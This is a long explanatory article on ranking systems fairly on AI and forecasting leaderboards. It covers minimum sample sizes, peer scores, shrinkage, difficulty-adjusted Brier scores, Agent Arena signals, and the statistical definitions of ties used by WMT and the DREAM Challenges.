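Some samples add little information because nearly every system gets them right. When the Terminal-Bench team prepared version 4.0, it dropped two tasks that could not distinguish the latest models it considered, since all of them had solved both tasks five times out of five. Forecasting boards have a similar problem. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a market price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Two forecasters who both say about 97% get nearly the same score, so these questions mostly test whether a forecaster avoids a blunder. A raw count of resolved questions includes these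 near-certain questions.

### Delay, cost and provisional listings

A higher minimum makes scores more reliable but delays them. OpenAI's GPT-5 was on Arena's text leaderboard on 7 August 2025. It first took part in a ForecastBench round on 31 August, and ForecastBench's 50-day wait delayed its listing there until 20 October, 74 days after its Arena listing. A developer may replace a model before it has a reliable rank. FutureSearch (2026), which builds forecasting bots, calls live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI" and does most of its development on questions whose answers are already known.

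A minimum number of runs also costs money, and more for some systems than for others. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The cost chart for version 3.0 goes up to $10,000 for a model's entry. A large company can afford five runs per task, but a university group with a new agent may not be able to, and the board would then leave out a system that might have done well.

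New versions of a benchmark add to the cost of testing. Terminal-Bench changes its main version number when the tasks or the agents' working conditions change, and developers must then run everything again. If only the grading changes, the organisers can regrade the stored results, which saves money and keeps the existing sample. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and others pay for the leaderboard's own experiments. An organiser who wants small developers on the board could use such grants to pay for their runs, which is fairer than lowering the minimum for them.

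Since March 2026, Arena has collected votes faster by turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into contests between two models. These votes have counted towards the rankings since 12 May, and Arena expects them to tighten the margins and settle ranks sooner. But they come from longer and harder conversations with more coding. They also favour the model on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for both biases in its rating formula, but because the mix of requests is different, the new votes still measure a somewhat different true score, and more votes cannot remove that difference.

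A provisional listing gives readers an early result without presenting it as final, but people may cite it as final anyway. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on ForecastBench's preliminary board, and some commentators announced that AI had caught up. In April, only one of the four still ranked above the median superforecaster. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, attributed the earlier result to noise in a small sample.

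That warning is fair, but the three reversals may not be three separate errors. Models from one company often make similar forecasts, so a few unlucky questions can lower all their scores together. If the models were close to the superforecasters, small changes in score could also move them above or below the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute says its stability analysis suggests that the early results are robust. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board.

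A good compromise is to have two thresholds. The board can list a system early with its score and margin, on a separate list or without a rank number, and rank it once it has enough samples to detect the smallest gap the board has chosen. On a voting board, 1,000 votes are nearly enough to rank a system if the smallest gap is 30 points. A 10-point gap requires about 9,500 votes, even if the other systems are already well measured. Some tournaments set no explicit minimum because they add up scores, so a system that has answered few questions can't rise far.

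## Scoring systems that answered different questions

A plain average ranks systems fairly only if they all answered the same questions. Forecasting boards rarely meet that condition, because bots join late, crash or skip questions, and a model released this year could not have entered last year's rounds. Averages then favour systems that answered easier questions, and systems with few answers can reach the top by luck.

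Suppose forecaster X answers question batches 1 and 2, and Y answers batches 2 and 3, all of equal size. X has a mean Brier score of 0.04 on batch 1 and 0.10 on batch 2. Y has 0.08 on batch 2 and 0.24 on batch 3, which is much harder. Lower scores are better, so X leads overall with 0.07 to Y's 0.16, although Y did better on the only batch that both answered. *An IRT forecasting model*, which applies the statistical theory behind many standardised exams to forecasting, warns that people's choice of events to forecast can make them look more or less expert.

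### The peer score

One way to allow for difficulty is to compare each forecaster with the others on the same question. Metaculus does this with its peer score, which starts from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. If forecaster i gave that outcome the probability p_i, and N forecasters answered, then

peer score of i = 100 × [ln p_i − the average of ln p_j over the other N − 1 forecasters].

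If three forecasters gave 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that happened, their peer scores would be +37.9, −5.3 and −32.6. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the peer scores on a question always add up to zero because the differences between forecasters cancel out. Everyone's log score is low on a hard question, so a poor forecast there barely lowers a forecaster's peer score if the others did just as badly. Peer scores still depend on who else answered, so a middling bot scores worse on a question that only strong bots attempt than it would against the full field.

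Peer scores also vary a lot from question to question. The confidence intervals that Metaculus published for the leading bots in its spring 2026 tournament imply a standard deviation of about 40 points. A bot no better than the field therefore has about one chance in six of averaging 20 or more over four questions. The tournament's winner averaged only 18.9 over 288 questions. When Metaculus first tried ranking its users by average peer score, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions.

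### Coverage thresholds

Metaculus then tried a minimum of 30 questions. The new leaders had all answered between 30 and 40. When Metaculus raised or lowered the minimum, the top places went to people who had answered 1 to 20 questions more than the new minimum. Someone one question short would not have been ranked at all.

The minimum was too low for scores this noisy. With a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 30 questions has a standard error of 7.3, so the luckiest of 100 ordinary forecasters could be expected to average about +18. A higher minimum would reduce the effect of luck but exclude more people.

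Thresholds work better when nearly every entrant can answer nearly every question. Dominus reports that ForecastBench lists a model only if it answered at least 95% of the questions asked. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, teams download 500 questions each round and have a day to return their forecasts. A working program therefore has little reason to miss any.

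The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from many teams during the pandemic, but some teams covered only certain states or weeks. To compare forecasts from the summer of 2020, the hub's researchers kept only models that covered at least half of the states and at least 12 of 15 weeks (Bracher, 2020). Two models could meet this rule with different sets of states. Larger states and weeks with many infections had more influence on the average error, so a model that left them out could look more accurate than it was.

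Bracher suggested comparing the models in pairs. In the example of X and Y, comparing them on shared questions would use only batch 2 and put Y ahead. This would discard half of each forecaster's answers, and the result would be misleading if Y's advantage on batch 2 did not hold elsewhere.

### Filling in missing answers

An organiser can also replace each missing answer with a default. ForecastBench fills in a model's missing forecasts with 50%, which gives each a Brier score of 0.25. A model that averages 0.10 on the 95% of questions it answered would score 0.1075 overall.

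A well-calibrated forecaster, whose 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time, cannot gain by leaving blanks under this rule. An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which never exceeds the 0.25 given for a blank. Leaving a question blank raises the expected score from 0.03 to 0.25 if the outcome looks 97% certain, but doesn't change it if the question is a coin flip. A model that scored 0.10 on the questions it answered but left half the questions blank would score 0.175 overall, with most of that coming from the blanks, so a board that uses this rule also needs a high coverage threshold.

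Some ways of filling in missing forecasts would reward people for not answering. If a leaderboard used the crowd's median forecast, a weak forecaster would do best to skip questions, because the median usually beats most of the people who contribute to it. Filling gaps with the average score, which is zero for peer scores, is safer than filling them with the average forecast.

Metaculus chose zeros for its long-run accuracy ranking. Anyone with fewer than 40 questions received enough virtual questions with a score of 0 to bring the total to 40, so an average of +40 on ten questions counted as +10. The current minimum is 30, according to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, and Metaculus no longer counts whole questions. It averages a forecaster's score on these boards over the whole life of each question, and uses "coverage" for the part of that life during which the forecaster had a prediction standing.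 A forecaster's place on the Peer Accuracy board depends on

sum of peer scores / sum of coverages,

and Metaculus treats a total coverage below 30 as 30. Fifty questions covered for half their lives count as 25.

Dividing by coverage removed a penalty for joining a question late. Suppose a forecaster has averaged +20 on 40 fully covered questions, then joins another halfway through and does just as well from then on. The time before joining counts as zero, so the score on that question is +10. The old rule divided the total of 810 by 41 questions, which lowered the average to 19.76, while the new rule divides it by the total coverage of 40.5, which keeps the average at 20.

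Any ranking by average can still discourage people from answering. A forecaster who averages +20 will lower that average by answering a question on which +10 is the most they can expect, even though +10 is a good result. Metaculus considered letting people make a final choice, before their first prediction on a question, about whether that question would count towards their average.

### Adding up the scores

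In tournaments, Metaculus ranks participants by the sum of their peer scores, and an unanswered question adds 0. Dividing every sum by the total number of questions does not change the order, so this is the same as ranking by an average in which every missing answer gets the field's mean score.

The spring 2026 bot tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.26 and came fifth. SynapseSeer averaged 16.87 but came third, because it answered 296 questions and Preseen-Chestnut answered only 228. Preseen-Chestnut would have overtaken SynapseSeer if it had averaged about 12 on the 69 questions it missed, and would have come second if it had matched its usual average on them.

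The data are not enough to tell which of the two is better. The 95% interval for the average is 11.9 to 24.6 for Preseen-Chestnut and 12.3 to 21.5 for SynapseSeer.

The effect was larger for bots that answered fewer questions. futuresearch answered 51 questions and finished 41st, and winstonBot answered 137 and finished 21st, although both had average scores high enough for the top five. Metaculus defends ranking by the sum of scores, arguing that both bots may have been lucky and that the rule encourages bots to answer more questions, which narrows everyone's margin of error.

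Ranking by total points favours above-average bots that run reliably throughout. A bot that averages 3.5 points on all 297 questions gets about 1,040 and beats one that averages 20 on 51 questions, which gets 1,020. Late entrants have little chance of a high place. Metaculus lets bots join at any time, starting in the middle of the table with 0 points, but a bot that joined halfway through would have needed about 25 points a question to match the tenth-place total of 3,750, and none of the top ten averaged more than 19.

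A bot that does worse than the field ranks below bots that have answered nothing, so its developer can protect its rank by skipping the types of question it handles badly.

What a score of zero means also affects which forecasters a sum favours. Metaculus has a second long-run board, Baseline Accuracy, which adds up scores measured against chance. On a yes-or-no question, a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. By November 2023 the average score was about +13, so a typical forecaster gains points by answering more questions. Someone who averages +13 on 300 questions gets 3,900 points, while someone who averages +40 on 60 gets 2,400. On a board that adds up peer scores, a typical forecaster gains nothing by answering more questions, because the average peer score is zero.

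Metaculus ranks by average score when systems have answered nearly the same number of questions. It compared 65 bots of its own, which ran the same prompt on different models, and listed them by average peer score. The top twelve had between 294 and 297 scored questions, so ranking by total score would have given nearly the same order.

### Shrinking small samples towards the mean

Finishing 41st is a harsh result for a high average on 51 questions, which is at least some evidence of skill. A milder correction is shrinkage, which pulls every average towards the mean of the field and pulls hardest on small samples. With peer scores, where the mean is zero, a simple version is

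shrunk average = average × n/(n + k),

where n is the number of questions answered and k sets the strength of the pull. If k is 50, an average of 20 on 51 questions falls to 10.1, while SynapseSeer's 16.87 on 296 falls only to 14.4. The formula gives every bot 50 virtual questions with a score of 0. Metaculus's rule adds them only for forecasters below the minimum, so it does not adjust the average of someone who has just reached it.

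| Bot | Questions | Average | Sum | Shrunk average (k = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 18.90 | 5,442 | 16.1 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 18.25 | 5,293 | 15.6 |
| SynapseSeer | 296 | 16.87 | 4,993 | 14.4 |
| manticAI | 293 | 16.01 | 4,690 | 13.7 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 18.26 | 4,162 | 15.0 |
| Imaginary bot | 51 | 20.00 | 1,020 | 10.1 |

Shrinkage would have moved Preseen-Chestnut from fifth place to third. The imaginary bot would be close behind the tournament's top ten, whose lowest shrunk average is 11.2.

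All these rules divide the same sum by different numbers. The plain average divides by n, the Metaculus minimum by n or 30, whichever is larger, and shrinkage by n + k. Ranking by the sum gives the same order as dividing every total by 297. Shrinkage therefore gives the same order as the average when k is very small and the same order as the sum when k is very large.

An organiser can estimate a suitable k from the data. If the bots' true averages follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and scores vary from question to question with standard deviation σ, the best estimate of a bot's true average uses k = σ²/τ². With σ at about 40, a k of 50 suits a field with a τ of about 5.7 points. If the bots differed more, with a τ of 10, k would be 16. The imaginary bot would then get 15.2 and SynapseSeer 16.0, and the imaginary bot would lead only if k were below 12.

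The choice of k can change the ranking, so the organiser should fix it, or the method for estimating it, before seeing the results. Shrinkage also assumes that little is known about a bot beyond its scores, but a new version of last season's winner should probably start from a better estimate than the field's mean.

For a reader who wants to know which bot is most skilled, the shrunk average is a better guide than the sum. Tournament organisers, however, want every question answered. The sum encourages this because a bot gains from answering any question on which it expects to score more than zero, whereas a bot with a shrunk average of 14 lowers that average by answering any question on which it expects less than 14.

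### Estimating how hard each question was

Shrinkage corrects for small samples but not for question difficulty. The peer score corrects for difficulty by comparing forecasters on the same questions, but a long-running leaderboard needs to compare systems that have no questions in common. ForecastBench ranked by plain Brier scores while every forecaster answered the same questions. It now estimates each question's difficulty and subtracts it from the Brier score.

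For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed-effects model:

b_ij = α_i + γ_j + ε_ij.

Here b_ij is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, α_i is the forecaster's general tendency to score badly, γ_j is the question's difficulty, and ε_ij is the part of the score that α_i and γ_j don't explain. The software finds the values of α and γ that best fit all the scores. A forecaster's adjusted score is the average of b_ij − γ_j over the questions it answered.

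The model fits the example of X and Y exactly. Only the difference between the two α values matters, so they can be set to average zero. X then has an α of 0.01 and Y has −0.01, and the difficulties of the three batches are 0.03, 0.09 and 0.25. Y ranks first by 0.02, the gap between the two on batch 2. If both had answered all three batches, the adjustment would have subtracted the same amount from each score and left the order by plain Brier score unchanged.

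The comparison of X and Y depends entirely on batch 2. If they had shared no questions, they could be compared only through other forecasters who had some questions in common with each. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2025. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, who had made their predictions in July 2024, so the two had to be compared through models from the period between. Each step in such a chain adds error. Three steps with independent standard errors of 0.01 each give a total standard error of about 0.017.

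ForecastBench also excludes a model from the difficulty estimates once more than a year has passed since the end of its training data, because its outdated knowledge would make new questions look harder than they are.

Benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers can make a similar adjustment. In the simplest form of item response theory, the theory that *An IRT forecasting model* takes from exams,

P(i answers j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))),

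where θ_i is the system's ability and δ_j the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the opponent.

### Using the market price as the measure of difficulty

For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench's tournament board simply sets the difficulty γ_j to the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 60% and the event happened, γ_j is 0.16. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 and an adjusted score of 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. Submitting the market price always gives an adjusted score of 0, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

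The price does not depend on who else entered, so a newcomer cannot change the difficulty estimates. Dominus compared five daily files of these estimates in August 2026 and found that none of the 2,987 market questions had changed on the tournament board, while all of them had changed on the baseline board, which uses fixed effects for market questions as well. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses fixed effects there because the baseline models have no tools to look up current information, which makes the due-date price an unfair standard. The institute plans to retire the baseline board.

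The price in the forecasters' prompt is ten days old by the due date. Over 3,175 resolved questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price had one of 0.0767, so a forecaster who copied the price in the prompt would have an adjusted score of about +0.008.

ForecastBench then adds a constant to make the adjusted scores look like ordinary Brier scores, and converts the result to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

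(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

The superforecasters' adjusted market score was −0.0173 in August. Adding the constant, 0.0769, gives 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6. The constant is the mean difficulty of all the market questions, so it changes as new questions resolve. In April it was lower, and the same adjusted score converted to 80.3. The superforecasters appeared to lose 4.7 points in four months although their forecasts had not changed. The constant is the same for everyone on any one date, so it does not affect the order by market score, but readers cannot compare April scores with August scores.

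### How well the difficulty adjustment works

The Forecasting Research Institute tested four ranking methods in simulations where it knew the true order of the forecasters. It measured the rank correlation between each method's order and the true one.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score, measured against a reference forecast | 0.78 |
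| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The simulations included cases in which forecasters found questions much harder or easier than the market did. The plain Brier score did clearly worst, which supports using some correction whenever question sets differ. It is less certain that the adjusted score would beat the peer score on live data, because that depends on how closely the simulated forecasters resemble real ones.

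Dominus checked the market-price version on 423,396 real forecasts and found that it favours systems with harder questions. On questions where the market's squared error was higher, the average forecaster's was higher by only about two-thirds as much, but the adjustment subtracts the full difference. If the market's mean squared error is 0.10 on one average system's questions and 0.06 on another's, the system with the harder questions will look better by about 0.013, even though the two are equally good. That gap is three-quarters of the superforecasters' margin over the market.

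The bias is smaller among strong forecasters. Dominus grouped the forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The average forecaster's result against the market differed by 0.035 between the groups where the market was most and least certain. The difference was 0.013 among the 90 entries that beat the market or could not be distinguished from it. Correcting for the questions that the superforecasters happened to get would change their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

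The comparison of AI systems with superforecasters depends on this adjustment, since, as Good Judgment stresses, the two groups answered different questions.

An organiser could subtract two-thirds of the market's error instead of all of it. Average forecasters would then no longer gain from hard questions, but someone who copied the market price would score better on easy questions than on hard ones. The institute prefers to subtract the full amount so that a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it.

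### Agent scores that counted only mistakes

A system's own behaviour can also determine which questions its score includes. This happened on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026 for models that carry out long tasks with tools such as web search and a command line. Arena assigns a random model to each session, so over many sessions every model gets a similar mix of tasks and Arena doesn't need to estimate their difficulty. It bases the scores on measures taken from session records, which it calls signals, instead of votes between two answers.

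Two of the original signals lost the benefit of random assignment because they looked only at what happened after a mistake. Steerability measured whether a model fixed a problem after the user corrected it. Bash Recovery counted how many more commands a model needed to run one that worked after a command failed in bash, a common command-line program. Better models make fewer mistakes, and their mistakes may be on the hardest parts of the work.

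Suppose model A fails on 2 of 100 commands, both in difficult situations, and needs four more attempts each time. Model B fails on 20, mostly through typing errors, and fixes each one on the next attempt. B has the better recovery time, at one attempt against four, although A is clearly more reliable. Similarly, suppose users correct A in 5 of 100 turns and A fixes 2 of those problems, while they correct B in 30 turns and B fixes 18. The original Steerability signal would rank B higher, 60% to 40%, even though B leaves 12 problems unresolved and A leaves 3.

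On 30 September 2026, Arena changed Steerability to evaluate every turn it can judge, so a model now gets credit for doing the work correctly the first time. Repeated corrections count more heavily against a model than one correction that it resolves at once. Arena said the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and the old score had missed this advantage.

On 12 October, Arena replaced Bash Recovery with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command. A model that fails on 2% of its commands scores better than one that fails on 20%, and sessions without any failures now count in a model's favour. The old signal also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if that command had nothing to do with the original problem.

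Arena also changed how it identifies failures. Its earlier rules flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures, and sometimes missed errors hidden by chains of commands. A language model now judges the purpose and outcome of each command. This should catch more real failures, but the judge may make mistakes, and Arena would need to check that the judge is not more lenient with some models than with others.

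The old measures are still useful to people who expect to correct a model often and want to know how well it responds. A score that combines correct first attempts with successful repairs doesn't show this. A board could publish the repair rate separately, next to the number of corrections it is based on, and leave it out of the ranking.

By 18 November, the overall ranking, now called the Agent Arena Index, was a simple average of four signals: task completion, praise against complaints, Steerability and Bash Reliability. Arena's help page on that date gave two definitions of Bash Reliability. One was failures caused by the model, and the other, the old definition, was the number of retries after a failure.

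Each score on the index is relative to the average model, and the help page warns that rankings can shift when a new model joins. But the formula Arena published in June subtracts the same baseline from every model's result, so a new entrant would move all the existing scores by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

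## Deciding when two systems are tied

Two comparable scores can still be too close to show which system is better. The organiser then needs a definition of a tie, because tied systems either share a place or go to a tie-break. Four definitions are common, and they often give different results. Suppose two models answer the same 2,000 questions and score 70.0% and 71.6%, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions.

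| Definition of a tie | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The scores are equal after rounding to whole percentages | Not tied: 70 and 72 |
| The 95% confidence intervals overlap | Tied: 68.0 to 72.0 and 69.6 to 73.6 |
| A paired test finds no significant difference | Not tied: equally good models would show so large a gap only about 2% of the time |
| The gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, here 2 points | Tied |

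### Rounding

The organisers of the 2020 programming contest at SIGMOD, a database conference, ranked teams by F-measure, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, rounded to two decimals. They explained the rule to a contestant, Wendi (2020), in *Question About Changes in "best submitted" timestamp*. Scores of 0.991 and 0.994 tie because both round to 0.99. Scores of 0.994 and 0.996 are closer together but do not tie, because 0.996 rounds to 1.00.

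The organisers' other reason for rounding was to protect the secret test data. A contestant who sees a precise score can change one answer, submit again and learn whether the change was right. On a test with 1,000 questions, one answer changes the accuracy by 0.001, which a two-decimal score usually hides. The change still shows when the score is at the edge of a rounding step, so rounding slows this kind of attack but doesn't stop it.

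Honest contestants lose information too. Wendi complained that teams could hardly tell whether a new solution was better than the last one. The board had replaced the team's submission of 26 March with one from about two weeks earlier because both scored 0.99.

The size of the rounding step often has little to do with the noise in the scores. If two systems answer 352 and 353 of 500 questions correctly, they score 70.4% and 70.6%. Rounding to whole percentages would give them 70% and 71%, so they would rank differently because of a single question, although each score has a standard error of about 2 points. A larger step would produce more ties, but two nearly equal scores could still round to different values.

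### Overlapping confidence intervals

Another common rule is to call two systems tied if their confidence intervals overlap. This produces too many ties. If one system scores 70 ± 2 and another 73 ± 2 on separate sets of questions, their 95% intervals run from 68 to 72 and from 71 to 75, so they overlap. But the standard error of each score is 1.02, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.02² + 1.02²) = 1.44. The 3-point gap is 2.1 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level.

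With these margins, a gap has to exceed 4 points before the intervals separate, but only 2.8 points to be significant. If the true gap were 4 points, the significance test would detect it about four times in five and the overlap rule only half the time. The two thresholds are proportionally closer when one score is much more precise than the other. With margins of ±10 and ±5, as for Arena's top two models in the earlier example, the intervals separate at 15 points and the gap becomes significant at about 11.

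Two 95% intervals that do not overlap always indicate a significant difference. An organiser who wants readers to compare intervals by eye can draw narrower ones. When the standard errors are equal, 83% intervals just touch at the point where the gap becomes significant. In the example, the 83% intervals would run from 68.6 to 71.4 and from 71.6 to 74.4, correctly showing a difference. Arena treats models with overlapping rank spreads as tied.

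### Paired tests

If two systems answer the same questions, a paired test can separate them more easily. Suppose models A and B score 70% and 72%, as in the earlier example, but on the same 500 questions. Both are right on 66% of the questions and both are wrong on 24%. A alone is right on 4%, and B alone on 6%. The standard error of the gap is then

√[(0.04 + 0.06 − 0.02²)/500],

or about 1.4 points, down from 2.9 for separate sets of questions.

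The gap of 2 points is still not decisive. The models get the same result on 450 questions, so all the evidence comes from the other 50, which B wins by 30 to 20. If the models were equally good, each of those 50 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five. That probability is called the p-value, and a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is below 0.05. B would have needed to win at least 33 of the 50 to reach that level. Detecting a true gap of this size with 80% power would take about 2,000 shared questions, or about 8,000 per model if the models were tested on separate sets.

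A paired test also requires a choice of what counts as one sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, which gave 570,000 results per model. When they treated every result as a separate sample, no models tied. When they averaged each model's results within a subject and treated the 57 subjects as the samples, some models tied, and three of them could have held fourth place.

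The two analyses give the same gaps between average scores but different standard errors. Treating every result as a sample shows which model did better on this particular test. Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know whether the order would probably hold on new subjects, and treating subjects as samples shows that.

The number of systems matters as well. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about five pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction to prevent this. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The drawback is that a pair with a p-value of 0.02 may be distinguishable on a board with two systems but tied on a board with 15, even though neither system's answers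 have changed.

### Why "not distinguishable" does not mean "equal"

Two systems can tie on a significance test just because the test is too small or too noisy. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a sample of texts translated by eight systems from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event where human annotation helps rank translation systems. WMT's own annotations separated the systems into only two groups, one containing seven systems. New annotations by the same method separated them into six groups, and annotations by the paper's own method, RATE, separated them into seven.

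The new annotators therefore judged most of the seven systems to differ in quality. The first set of annotations had been too noisy to tell them apart. Separating systems into more groups does not prove that the ranking is better, however, because annotators can consistently agree on the wrong qualities. For its 2026 evaluation, WMT (2026) planned to switch to contrastive human judgements, which should also help to separate close systems if annotators see competing translations together.

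Very large samples create the opposite problem, because a paired test on 570,000 results per model can detect gaps too small to matter to any user. Neuhof and Benjamini deal with this by setting an indifference margin, δ, the largest difference in true score that the organiser considers unimportant. The test checks whether one model's true score is higher than the other's by more than δ. With δ set at 2 percentage points, the MMLU models that had all been distinguishable without a margin had overlapping rank intervals.

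It is better to compare the margin with the whole confidence interval for the gap than to call two systems tied whenever the observed gap is below the margin, because the observed gap is noisy. In the example with 500 shared questions, two equally good models would show a gap of at least 2 points about one time in five. The table makes this comparison for a 2-point margin, assuming that exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions.

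| Shared questions | Observed gap | 95% interval for the true gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 points | −0.8 to 4.8 | Undecided |
| 5,000 | 0.5 points | −0.4 to 1.4 | Equal for practical purposes |
| 20,000 | 1.0 points | 0.6 to 1.4 | Different, but too little to matter |
| 5,000 | 4.0 points | 3.1 to 4.9 | Different by more than the margin |

Under Neuhof and Benjamini's test, every pair in the table would count as tied except the one with the 4-point gap. That includes the undecided pair, whose true gap could be nearly 5 points. An organiser can claim that two systems are practically equal only when the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. A board could mark practically equal pairs differently from undecided ones, because more samples would help only with the undecided pairs.

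A margin also makes it harder for a better system to win outright. With 5,000 shared questions, a system needs a true lead of about 3.3 points to have an 80% chance of beating a 2-point margin. The organiser should therefore base the margin on what users would notice. Neuhof and Benjamini accept a margin estimated from the scores, but only if the organiser uses separate data or tightens the test to allow for the estimate. Otherwise an organiser could look at the results and pick the margin that lets a favoured system share first place.

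### Ties that do not carry over

Ties based on a test or a margin are not transitive, so A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A beats C. If A scores 74, B 72 and C 70, each with a margin of ±2 from separate samples, a gap must exceed 2.8 points to be significant. A and B are tied, and so are B and C, but A's 4-point lead over C is significant.

Systems are difficult to sort into tiers when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A is demonstrably better than C. If the organiser puts every tied pair in the same tier, A and C share a tier despite the difference between them. If the top tier includes only the leader and the systems tied with it, A and B are in the top tier and C is in the next, although B and C are tied. The top tier then also depends on which system leads, so if A withdrew, C would join B in the top tier even though C's results had not changed.

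Rounding avoids this problem because each score falls into exactly one step. But it separates systems whose scores are on either side of a boundary between steps, however close those scores are.

### Clusters in the WMT translation rankings

WMT has had to group many such tied systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes the method for the 2025 conference. For most language pairs, professional translators marked the errors in each translated passage, usually a paragraph, and scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers sorted the systems by average score and compared them with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level. This paired test takes the difference between two systems' scores on each passage, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour one system.

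Each system then gets a range of ranks, which extends up and down the list from the system's own row until it reaches a system that is significantly different. Finally, the organisers divide the list into clusters, cutting it wherever no range crosses the cut.

For translation from English to Italian, this worked well at the top. Four systems scored between 78.7 and 79.4, each with a range of 1 to 4, and the next system scored 75.5. For Czech to Ukrainian, the ties were not transitive:

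| System | Average score | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 1–2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 1–3 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 91.8 | 2–3 |

GPT-4.1 ties with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT. All three are in the top cluster by the definition of a cluster, so Shy-hunyuan-MT gets the same status as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A long chain of overlapping rank ranges can put entries with very different scores in one cluster. For English to Chinese, the chain runs from second place to eighteenth, so one cluster holds 17 entries, including a human translation, with average scores from 88.2 to 75.7. The rank ranges are much more informative here, since the range is 2 to 4 for the best system in the cluster and 17 to 18 for the worst.

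In the same ranking, a larger lead in average score did not always mean a significant difference on the Wilcoxon test. The leader, Algharb, was significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT with a lead of 0.2 points, while Claude 4 was not distinguishable from DeepSeek-V3 despite leading it by 1.9.

This can happen because the test uses the order of the differences and not their full size. Suppose system X is 1 point better than Y on 90 passages and 15 points worse on the other 10. Y's average is 0.6 points higher, so the board would list Y above X, but the Wilcoxon test strongly favours X. An organiser who ranks by average score can avoid this by using a paired t-test, which tests the average difference. On MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini got the same rank intervals from both tests except when they treated subjects as the samples.

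### Ties in the DREAM Challenges

The DREAM Challenges, a series of open competitions on biomedical prediction problems, define a tie by how often the leader would stay ahead if the test data were slightly different. The organisers bootstrap the test cases, typically 1,000 times, and score every submission on each of the resulting sets. If the leader beats another submission in a fraction f of these sets, the measure of evidence is

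K = f / (1 − f),

which they call a Bayes factor. A submission ties with the leader if K is below a threshold.

The organisers of a challenge on reading mammograms told a contestant that they sampled patients instead of single images, because images of one patient's two breasts are related. The top two teams had AUCs of 0.678 and 0.669, where AUC is the chance that a model gives a random cancer case a higher risk than a random healthy one. K was about 2, far below the threshold of 19, so the teams were tied.

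Most of the other challenges use a threshold of 3. *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* applies it to predictions of how strongly drug compounds bind to a family of proteins, and *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* applies it to methods for finding groups of related genes. The DREAM scoring code, *R/bootstrap.R*, also defaults to 3 when checking whether a team's new submission beats its previous one.

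Choosing 3 or 19 as the threshold makes a large difference. The table shows what each one means if the resampled gaps follow a bell curve.

| Threshold for K | Share of resamples the leader must win | Gap needed, in standard errors | How often two equally good submissions would appear to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.97 | 33% |
| 19 | 95% | 1.64 | 10% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1.96 | 5% |

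The mammography organisers described a threshold of 19 as equivalent to a p-value of 0.05. That is correct for a one-sided test, in which the organiser decides beforehand which submission is expected to be better. Here the scores determine the leader, so the error rate doubles to 10%, and keeping it at the usual 5% requires a threshold of 39. The model that won by 30 questions to 20 would have a K of about 12, so it would win outright with a threshold of 3 but tie with a threshold of 19.

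Some participants in the mammography challenge objected to calling K a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor normally compares how probable the data are under two competing hypotheses, and a value of 10 or more is strong evidence on published scales. The organisers replied that the bootstrap odds approximate a Bayes factor if neither submission is favoured beforehand. But K is roughly (1 − p)/p, where p is a one-sided p-value, so the p-value is the better guide to what a threshold on K means.

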